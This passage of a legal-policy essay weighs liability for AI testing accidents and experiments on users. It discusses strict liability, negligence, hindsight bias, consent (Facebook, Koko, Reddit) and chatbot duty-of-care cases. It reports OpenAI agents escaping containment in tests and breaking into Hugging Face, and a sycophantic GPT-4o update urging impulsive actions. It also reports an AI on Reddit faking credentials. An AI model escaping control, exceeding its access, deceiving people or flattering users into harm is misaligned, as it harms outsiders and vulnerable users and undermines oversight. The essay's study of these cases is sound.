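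Slabe wants a criminal offence partly because victims may have commercial reasons not to sue. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. A conviction would also publicly condemn the company responsible, and a court could order it to withdraw a model or build a supervised compliance programme. Slabe expects few convictions and mainly hopes to change how companies behave. Much would depend on the threshold for damage, since an intrusion that did little might fall below it even if the company had been extremely careless.

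### Benefits, reluctant courts and careful companies

The main objection to strict liability is that it ignores benefits to others. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice uses the lessons to empty someone's crypto wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely because its model taught well. Some supporters of strict liability, including Weil (2024) in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would reward the benefits with subsidies, which Ramakrishnan considers too blunt a tool.

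Weil and other supporters could instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. This would resolve the coding teacher example, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could tell which capabilities qualify, because attacking infrastructure autonomously, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding them in simple code differ mainly in how much risk they create. Judges would have to weigh that risk much as they do in negligence cases, and they might overlook the benefits of a hacking model that also helps defenders.

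A legislature could instead define the rule by the harm. Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and leave negligence law in place for everything else. This rule avoids classifying capabilities, but an ordinary break-in during a test would still fall under negligence law. The proposals from Abungu and Slabe largely avoid the problem of benefits, because a court applying either one could still ask whether a risk was reasonable.

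American courts have also been reluctant to extend strict liability to useful activities. The Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions cite a federal appeals court that refused to apply it even to making PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Ramakrishnan adds that courts generally refuse to apply it to selling dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to using them. This is a serious obstacle for claims over released models, but it matters less for internal experiments, where the company uses the model itself.

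Legislation would get around the courts' reluctance, and the crime Slabe proposes would require it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) warns that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies and go out of date, and he prefers general rules. His warning applies to Slabe's proposal and the model bill, but less to Weil and Porcaro's attempt to use the abnormally dangerous category, which is a general rule much older than AI.

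The last objection is that strict liability burdens careful and careless companies alike. Slabe raises it against strict criminal liability, arguing that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. The objection is less persuasive in civil law, where a careful company should have fewer accidents and so pay less. But Ramakrishnan points out that under strict liability, a company's lawyers could no longer tell its leaders that better testing may protect it in court, as they can under negligence law.

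Slabe answers this objection with a defence, and Abungu does so by still requiring the victim to prove carelessness. Weil and Porcaro would make even a careful company pay, because otherwise the people it injured would bear the loss.

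## The view that accidents in AI testing are rarely negligence

Developers and their lawyers can answer calls for strict liability by arguing that most companies whose tests go wrong were reasonably careful, so even ordinary negligence law, properly applied, should rarely make them liable. They can add that testing powerful models is new, that accidents look more predictable in hindsight, and that the public is safer if companies look for dangers.

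### Old tests and new standards

Whether a decision was negligent depends on what the company knew, or should have known, at the time. Suppose a company tested a model in 2024 on a computer that could reach one outside server to download software, and nobody had yet seen a model misuse such a connection. Jurors who hear the case in 2028 may have read about a dozen models that did. Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns in *Negligence & AI* that what was unforeseeable one year may count as foreseeable the next. Och says defendants may argue that no settled industry standard existed at the time, that they followed prevailing practice and that the claimant is relying on hindsight.

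Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the lack of a clear standard has long held back negligence claims against software developers. Even one supporter of strict liability expects this to protect AI companies, predicting on the blog of LawAI, a legal research institute, that courts will ask only whether a company used well-established safety practices. A company running a new kind of test would then rarely lose, since few safety practices for it would be well established.

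This defence is good for some tests but poor for others. There may be no agreed way to test a frontier model, but security researchers have long studied malicious software on isolated machines. A company could hardly claim that this precaution was unknown. Courts can also find a whole industry's practice careless, as one did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios.

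Och notes that claimants may also cite a company's internal policies and public promises as evidence of the care it should have taken. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, similarly alleges that the company broke its internal policies in the testing that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. However, the suit is for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence.

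Ball would rather settle the standard in advance. He considers a compromise that would protect a company from liability if it met best practices set by the industry or a standards body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. That would not help a company whose own test had escaped containment, because no customer would have misused the model.

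### Hindsight bias

Once people know that something happened, they tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. This hindsight bias is a problem for negligence law because a jury hears about a precaution only after the accident it might have prevented.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect on 76 Stanford undergraduates, randomly assigned to three groups. Each group watched a slide show with a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The first group heard a city committee discuss whether to employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris got stuck under it and dammed the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the expense was justified only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. These students had to estimate that chance and decide whether the city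 should employ the operator.

The second group heard almost the same evidence, presented as a trial. The city had decided against an operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told these students to use the same 10% threshold and to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. The third group heard the same trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently.

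Only 24% of the first group, who did not know about the flood, would have hired the operator. In the second group, who did know, 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge's warning made almost no difference, as 56.0% of the third group, who heard it, also held the city liable. Most people who knew about the flood therefore held the city liable for a decision that three-quarters of the first group would have made.

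The experiment was so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percentage points. The students did not deliberate as a jury would, and nobody told them that a claimant has the burden of proof. The evidence was also finely balanced. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, which is close to the 10% threshold, but it had never risen as high as the new bridge. Hindsight probably matters most in close cases like this one, and less when a company has ignored repeated warnings.

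Kamin and Rachlinski also mention that the error may lie partly with the people deciding in advance, who may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. A company eager to release a model could easily make this mistake.

An accident can also be legitimate evidence of how risky a test was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for handling such evidence haphazardly. Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that a test had a 1% or a 10% chance of letting a model escape. After learning that the model escaped, the juror should consider the 10% figure ten times as likely as the 1% figure. But the juror must still decide whether the company could have discovered the risk beforehand.

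Documents written before the accident are therefore especially valuable. The California Attorney General called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", but only four months after it happened. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that the attack looks foreseeable only in hindsight.

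### Testing as a precaution

The best argument for the developers is that testing a dangerous capability is itself a way of taking care. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran its cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards partly to work out what protection its models would need on release. A company that skips such tests has to release its model without knowing how dangerous it is, and its customers, or strangers, may discover the danger instead. If courts treated every escape from a test as negligence, they would punish companies for looking for dangers early, while companies that didn't look would go unpunished at least until a released model hurt someone.

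A test can easily be worth some risk to outsiders. For example, a test might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage, which is an expected harm of $10,000. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage after release, it prevents $1 million of expected harm, and the company should clearly run it. But if the company could remove the risk to outsiders by spending $5,000 to isolate the test machine, and would learn just as much, leaving out that precaution would fail the Hand formula. The precaution costs less than the $10,000 of expected harm it would prevent, so omitting it fails even though the test's expected benefit far exceeds its expected harm.

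The argument is strong against the claim that a company should not have tested at all, but weak against the claim that it should have tested more safely. It becomes much stronger if isolation would have spoiled the test, for example because the company needed to know how the model behaves with real internet access. OpenAI seems to think safer testing is possible. After separate incidents in tests that outside organisations ran on its models, it said it wanted independent labs to continue evaluating them rigorously and safely, and promised to review how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards.

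OpenAI also calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. That description helps a defendant who says that few people appreciated the danger before July 2026, but it will make the same defence harder for any developer whose test escapes containment later.

### The incentive not to look

Liability may also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because the record of an investigation shows what the company knew. Ramakrishnan adds that the record may help claimants prove that the product caused the harm. Makers of other dangerous products have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often push them to test anyway. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI, so he thinks a purely self-interested AI developer probably has even less reason to test.

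Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and a $5 million repair would then reduce the damage to $20 million. The expected cost to everyone is $20 million without the test and $6 million with it, including the test itself and any repair.

The company cares about its own costs. If it does not test, victims will struggle to prove carelessness, so suppose they have a 20% chance of winning. The company can then expect to pay $4 million (20% of 20% of $100 million). If it tests and the victims' chances stay the same, its expected cost falls to $2.8 million, so it will run the test. But the victims' lawyers may obtain the test report and use it to show the jury that the company released a model it knew to be flawed. If this raises the victims' chance of winning to 80%,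 the company's expected cost with testing rises to $5.2 million, so it will not run the test.

The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. A company that found a flaw and repaired most of it could reasonably tell a jury that it had been careful, and its test report might help its case. A company is most tempted to stay ignorant when it expects to find a flaw it cannot repair or does not want to pay to repair.

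Similarly, records can matter when a company chooses how to release a model. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can log what people do with it, but if it publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that because victims must prove causation, companies have an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. He adds that negligence law, unlike strict liability, at least creates an opposing incentive, because a jury may find it careless to publish the weights without a good reason.

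Disclosure carries similar risks. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. In late September, Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reported that a group called LASST had sued over the hack. OpenAI says the case is without merit. California sued in November, citing OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to say less, but secrecy is risky too, since the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details. OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the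 break-in before OpenAI admitted its part, but companies have more choice about whether to disclose accidents that no outsider has noticed.

Developers could add that liability achieves little in return where the stakes are highest. Ball finds that it only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. But lawsuits also uncover information, since, as Ramakrishnan notes, claimants who have to prove carelessness must investigate how a company managed its risks. He cites evidence that such investigations have contributed to car recalls.

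Courts can also reduce the reward for ignorance by treating a failure to investigate as careless. The ruling in *Lance v. Wyeth* already covers dangers that a drug company should have known about, so a company cannot escape liability by not looking. In the example above, the company would go back to testing once victims of an untested model had more than a 26% chance of winning. But the victims would still have to show that a test would have found the flaw and led the company to repair it, which is difficult if nobody ran one.

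Legislatures could go further. Ramakrishnan suggests that a company found liable should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. If the company in the example had to pay double damages for failing to test, its expected cost of not testing would rise from $4 million to $8 million, more than the $5.2 million cost of testing.

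Ramakrishnan doubts that even these penalties would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks. A company that has to test and report its results can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. It might still design a test that is unlikely to find anything, so he also wants independent experts or officials to have the power to check its work.

Reporting rules that exempt tests would leave part of this problem unsolved. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report certain serious events, including losing control of a model. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the requirement would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying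 to make a system misbehave). The bill would therefore not require a developer to report losing control of a model during a formal test.

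## The view that experimenting on people without consent is wrong in itself

Negligence and strict liability both depend on harm. On another view, a company can wrong people just by experimenting on them without their consent, even if the experiment does not harm them. This view comes from medical research, and among AI experiments it applies most directly to A/B tests and other trials on a product's own users.

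### The standard for research on people

The modern rules began with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of standards for judging the Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners. In 1974, after a series of US research scandals, Congress created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind such rules. The commission's Belmont Report (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, names three principles.

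Respect for persons means that people should normally enter research voluntarily and with adequate information, and that those less able to decide for themselves, such as children, are entitled to protection. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid doing harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It would be unfair, for example, to test a drug on poor patients if only rich ones could later afford it.

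An ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, applies these principles to each study before it starts. Under HHS's *45 CFR 46*, the board's criteria include minimising risk, keeping data confidential and protecting vulnerable people.

Even in this system, boards can waive consent for some studies that carry only minimal risk, which Health Information & the Law defines as risk no greater than people generally meet in daily life or routine examinations. The claim that experimenting without consent is always wrong is therefore stricter than the standard it is based on. A more defensible claim is that a company needs either consent or an independent reviewer's judgement that the study can proceed without it.

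### Why the federal rules rarely bind companies

The Common Rule is the main set of federal regulations based on the Belmont Report. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that its definition of a human subject includes anyone from whom an investigator obtains information through "intervention or interaction", and that intervention can mean manipulating a person's environment. Many A/B tests arguably qualify, because they change what people see on a screen to find out how they react. The activity must also be research, which the Belmont Report describes as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that only wants to know which version of its own app people prefer might not meet that condition.

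The more important limit is that the Common Rule applies only to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, so a company that pays for its own experiment usually doesn't have to obtain consent or consult a board. When the government revised the rule, it declined to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). But the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, and Maryland applies the federal standard to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

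This gap is hard to defend morally, because a person in an experiment faces the same risk whether a federal agency or a company pays for it.

### Facebook's news-feed experiment

The best-known dispute about consent in company research concerns an experiment on Facebook. It involved little AI by today's standards, but it raised the same issue as an A/B test of a chatbot. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people from 11 to 18 January 2012 to see whether their friends' emotions would affect their own.

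Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, but it stayed visible on the page of the friend who posted it. Each group had its own control group, for which Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

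The effects were tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of all the words they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. People who posted that week wrote about 200 words on average, so the largest change was about one fewer positive word for every five people.

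Word counts are also a crude measure of how people feel, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone became noticeably sadder. But the average effect can be small even when a few people are affected much more. The paper reports selecting users only on the condition that they viewed Facebook in English, which would not have excluded teenagers or people with depression.

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. But that general policy did not mention this study or its risks. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, did not review the project under its rules for research on people, on the grounds that Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

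After a public outcry, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. In it, editor-in-chief Inder Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma added that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The statement criticized Facebook but did not find that it had broken the law.

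The case against Facebook is therefore mainly about procedure. An ethics board might well have waived consent for such a mild intervention, perhaps on condition that Facebook excluded minors and told users afterwards. But the university left the experiment to Facebook, which had no duty to ask a board.

### Koko's trial of GPT-3

Koko is an online service on which people with mental health problems ask other users for support. In October 2022, it let users draft replies with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and then edit, send or reject the drafts. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reported that the trial involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 AI-assisted messages. (Despite the headline, the model was GPT-3.) According to Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those written by people alone, and response times halved.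 Koko still ended the trial after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile".

Morris described the trial on Twitter in January 2023 and wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each AI-assisted reply carried a notice that the sender had written it with "Koko Bot". In later tweets quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, he called the feature "opt-in" and said everyone knew about it. New Scientist updated its article *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to reflect his clarification.

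Morris also seems to have thought that the experiment was exempt from informed consent requirements, according to *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* gives the standard user agreement as his reason. Some critics accused Koko of breaking federal consent law, but this looks wrong unless Koko had federal funding or was subject to the separate rules on medical products.

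If Morris's account is accurate, Koko disclosed its use of the bot, but in a way that was closer to notice than to informed consent. The person writing the reply apparently chose whether to use the bot. The person asking for help could have learned about it from the sign-up explanation or from a label on a message that had already arrived, and neither would necessarily have explained the risks. No ethics board reviewed the trial. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking mental health support are vulnerable, and that companies trying something outside standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing.

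In Koko's favour, a human could check every message, and the company stopped the experiment quickly. But the check was weaker than it sounds because, as Torous pointed out, the users giving support on such services are untrained.

Consent was more clearly absent from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the experiment's AI-generated comments and calls the experiment unauthorised. The researchers discontinued it. The forum prohibited undisclosed bots, and in some comments the AI claimed a false identity, including professional credentials and experiences of trauma. Members also objected that the AI had personalised its arguments to them without permission. *How Far Did They Go?* suggests that such experiments can harm a community as well as its individual members, and that standard consent forms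 do not address the harm to the community.

### Releasing a product as an experiment on the public

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, applies the objection to generative AI as a whole as well as to particular trials. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she writes that software companies have got the public used to being test subjects by keeping products in "continual beta" and watching what users do with them. She calls generative AI an extreme case because companies release it without any formal process for considering the harm it might do. Students have used it to cheat in exams, and lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that it invented. Regulation mostly makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, although in her view they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants regulators to update their definition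 of experimentation to cover this kind of testing.

The Belmont Report only partly supports her. It says that a procedure does not count as research merely because it is new or untested, so releasing a poorly understood chatbot would not automatically require review. But it also says that radically new procedures should be formally researched early on to find out whether they are safe and effective, and that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed to protect its subjects. A company that releases a chatbot and then systematically studies how distressed users respond to different versions looks much more like a researcher than one that only sells it.

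Taylor's examples also show why individual consent would not be enough. A student can agree to use a chatbot, but the other students whose grades lose their value have not agreed to anything. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) tries to solve this problem. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks, and treats its introduction into society as a social experiment.

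He gives several reasons why informed consent suits such experiments badly. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology will affect. If it were possible, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. And nobody can give people full information about risks that are still unknown. He therefore goes back to the broader principles behind consent and derives 16 conditions from them:

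- **Avoiding harm:** There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. The experimenters monitor the effects while respecting privacy, and are able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible, expand gradually, avoid locking society into the technology, and do not undermine its ability to cope with surprises.
- **Doing good:** It is reasonable to expect some social benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
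- **Respecting autonomy:** The subjects are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- **Justice:** Vulnerable people are left out, given extra protection or given a particular share of the benefits. The risks and benefits are fairly distributed, and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

These are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and van de Poel warns against using them as a checklist. They can support different judgments of the same experiment. Koko's trial was small and brief, and Koko proved willing to stop, but its subjects were vulnerable and no outside body had approved it. Subjects may also find it hard to withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employee may be unable to avoid a new system without changing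 jobs.

Van de Poel's framework is more useful than a strict consent rule for experiments that endanger strangers. A rule against exposing anyone to risk without their consent would forbid ordinary driving as well as trials of self-driving cars. Under van de Poel's conditions, a state permit could count as democratic approval for a road test even though the pedestrians never agreed to it. But pedestrians can't practically withdraw from the test, so the company would need to do more to contain the risk and compensate anyone hurt. Containment matters even more for a capability evaluation, because its possible victims don't know about it.

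No institution exists to give the approval. Van de Poel leaves open how the public debate about new technologies should be organised, and most AI experiments have no equivalent of the state permit.

### Comparing two policies that people already accept

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks critics of company experiments often compare them with the wrong alternative. A company that can't run an A/B test may impose one of the two versions on everybody, without consent and without finding out whether it works. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, mention the education company Pearson, which was criticized for showing encouraging messages in its software to students at some schools and not others. Students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have shown the messages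 to every student, and probably nobody would have complained.

Meyer and her co-authors ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on the back of every doctor's badge, some that the director put up posters, and some that the director assigned patients at random to one method or the other to compare them. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.93 for the badges and 4.35 for the posters, but 2.74 for the experiment.

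The participants' comments suggest that many people think about consent inconsistently. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. Health professionals reacted to the tests much as laypeople did.

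The finding is disputed. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn ran six studies of corporate experiments and found that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when it involved deception or lacked consent. The finding also has a statistical problem. Suppose 20% of people dislike only the badges and another 20% dislike only the posters. Each policy has 80% support, but 40% of people have a reason to object to a test that includes both, even if they have nothing against experiments. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) checked seven of the nine scenarios and say that correcting for this removes the effect in all seven.

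In reply, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, showed all three options to each of 1,955 people. They found the inconsistency in 37% of people, who rated the test below both policies, and by a stricter measure in 24%, who called the test inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate. When ranking the three options, 44% put the test last and 37% put it first.

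The one scenario about AI, which concerned decisions about self-driving cars, gives Meyer only weak support. In the original study, 11.5% of participants objected to one policy, 19.0% to the other and 28.0% to the test. Dislike of the policies could explain the whole result, since the objections to them add up to 30.5%. Of the five scenarios that Heck and colleagues used, this was the only one in which people on average rated the test higher than the policy they liked less.

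Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. A team led by Nina Mazar reproduced it in a close copy of an original study but mostly did not find it in six altered versions, and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the altered versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell why the effect disappeared.

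These surveys cannot show whether consent is morally necessary. Someone who notices the inconsistency could decide that companies should also ask before imposing untested policies, and Meyer and colleagues agree that this demand is often reasonable. Their argument also applies only when neither option is objectionable or clearly better than the other. Two layouts for an app may meet that condition, but it is much less clear that Facebook's experiment did, since many users would presumably have objected if Facebook had hidden their friends' happy posts from everyone. The argument fails for an A/B test of a more flattering chatbot if the company already suspects that flattery makes some users dependent.

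### The moral wrong and the legal one

If experimenting without consent is wrong in itself, the wrong is complete as soon as the experiment starts, and Koko could not undo it by showing that recipients liked the messages. Negligence, by contrast, requires damage. A Facebook user who could prove that the experiment had made her a little gloomier for a week would almost certainly have no claim.

Medical law shows the same difference. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a doctor can be negligent for failing to tell a patient about a serious risk of treatment. The patient can win damages only if the harm occurs and a reasonable person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment. Treating someone with no consent at all is battery, a separate wrong that requires no proof of injury. Judge Cardozo wrote in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914)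 that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. But battery requires physical contact, so it would not cover a manipulated news feed or a message from a chatbot.

Other laws may apply even when nobody is hurt. A company that misleads its users about an experiment could violate consumer protection or privacy law, and the EU's AI Act requires informed consent for some tests in real-world conditions.

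Consent becomes more important in a negligence case once someone has been injured. A company can hardly argue that a user accepted the risk of an experiment it never mentioned, and failing to mention it may itself be the careless act. Suppose a company tests a more flattering chatbot on people who don't know about the test, and one of them becomes delusional and hurts himself. A warning would have taken very little effort or money, and might have led him to decline or his family to notice the change sooner. The company could answer that a warning would have changed users' behaviour and spoiled the test. That is a weak excuse if it could have asked for volunteers without telling them which version they would get, as drug trials routinely do.

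## To whom care is owed: chatbots released to the public

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that accidentally made ChatGPT much more flattering. It withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually detailed account of its testing. Anyone who sues for negligence over a release like this must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. Companies dispute that duty most strongly when the claimant is a user who was already vulnerable, a stranger whom a user attacked, or someone who suffered only distress or financial loss.

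### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. To update such a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company thinks the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

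The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no specific test for it before release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users.

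OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and about a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the updated model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

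Both the A/B test and the full release were experiments on users, and the A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model, and a flattering model is likely to do well on all of these. It was also small. If a sycophantic chatbot would seriously harm one user in 100,000, a test on 50,000 people would have about a 60% chance of including no such users, and any it did include might well give the chatbot a thumbs-up. A release to 500 million people would reach about 5,000 of them.

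The main argument that OpenAI was careless is that it had no test for sycophancy. The testers' comments are weaker evidence, because they were vague and probably look more significant in hindsight. But OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. It had discussed the risk, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Waiting a few weeks to build a test would have done little harm, because nobody urgently needed the update's improvements in personality and helpfulness. OpenAI could also have offered the model to volunteers first, as it later said it planned to do with some updates.

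Withdrawing the update quickly limited the damage but does not excuse releasing it. Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment include expanding gradually, but OpenAI expanded from a small group to everyone in about two days. It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had too little detail. Users therefore had little reason to distrust a chatbot that had suddenly become more enthusiastic about their ideas.

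No court has found that the update injured anyone. Adam Raine, whose parents' suit is the best known, died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the rollout. The suits over GPT-4o mostly concern the model's behavior over months, not just the few days the update was live. The episode may matter more as evidence of notice. By May 2025, OpenAI knew that a version of its model could reinforce harmful emotions and that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

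### Users who are already vulnerable

The law does not usually make people liable for failing to prevent someone else's suicide. The main exception is for those with custody of the person, such as a hospital, because they can supervise and restrain a patient. Character Technologies relied on this rule in *Garcia*, arguing that it had no special relationship with 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. His mother conceded that the company had no physical control over him but argued that its control over the chatbot was enough. Judge Anne Conway noted that the mother had cited no authority for this argument.

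Conway instead found a duty under Florida's broad rule about foreseeable risks, which applies only if the defendant can control the risk. Setzer's mother alleged that the defendants knew their chatbot was dangerous. If so, Conway reasoned, they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it to the public and could have controlled that risk, so they had a duty to reduce it or take precautions.

This seems the better way to think about an experiment on users, because a company that releases a poorly understood chatbot creates a risk rather than merely failing to rescue someone already in danger. But Conway was ruling on untested allegations, and no appeals court reviewed her decision. She dismissed the case after the settlement of January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement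 or reopen the case for good cause.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim that OpenAI was negligent in designing ChatGPT and in failing to warn of its dangers. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and found it "always validating". They argue that OpenAI had a duty to build in protections for vulnerable users, such as teenagers with mental health problems.

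OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to the summary of its defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says he had suicidal thoughts for years, consulted other sources, including a suicide forum, and tricked ChatGPT by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. The law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

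The misuse argument is fairly weak on the question of duty. Any developer could predict that a teenager might claim to be writing a story, so a court could reasonably expect the developer to prepare for it. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest it had taken some precautions. But they also help the parents, who can ask why the conversations continued after the system had detected so many signs of danger.

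*Raine* is now one of a large group of coordinated cases known as JCCP 5431. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other claimants asked for a single judge to handle their suits and *Raine* together. OpenAI supported the request and Adam's father opposed it. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for 12 cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He also paused nearly all activity in those cases until a coordination judge took over.

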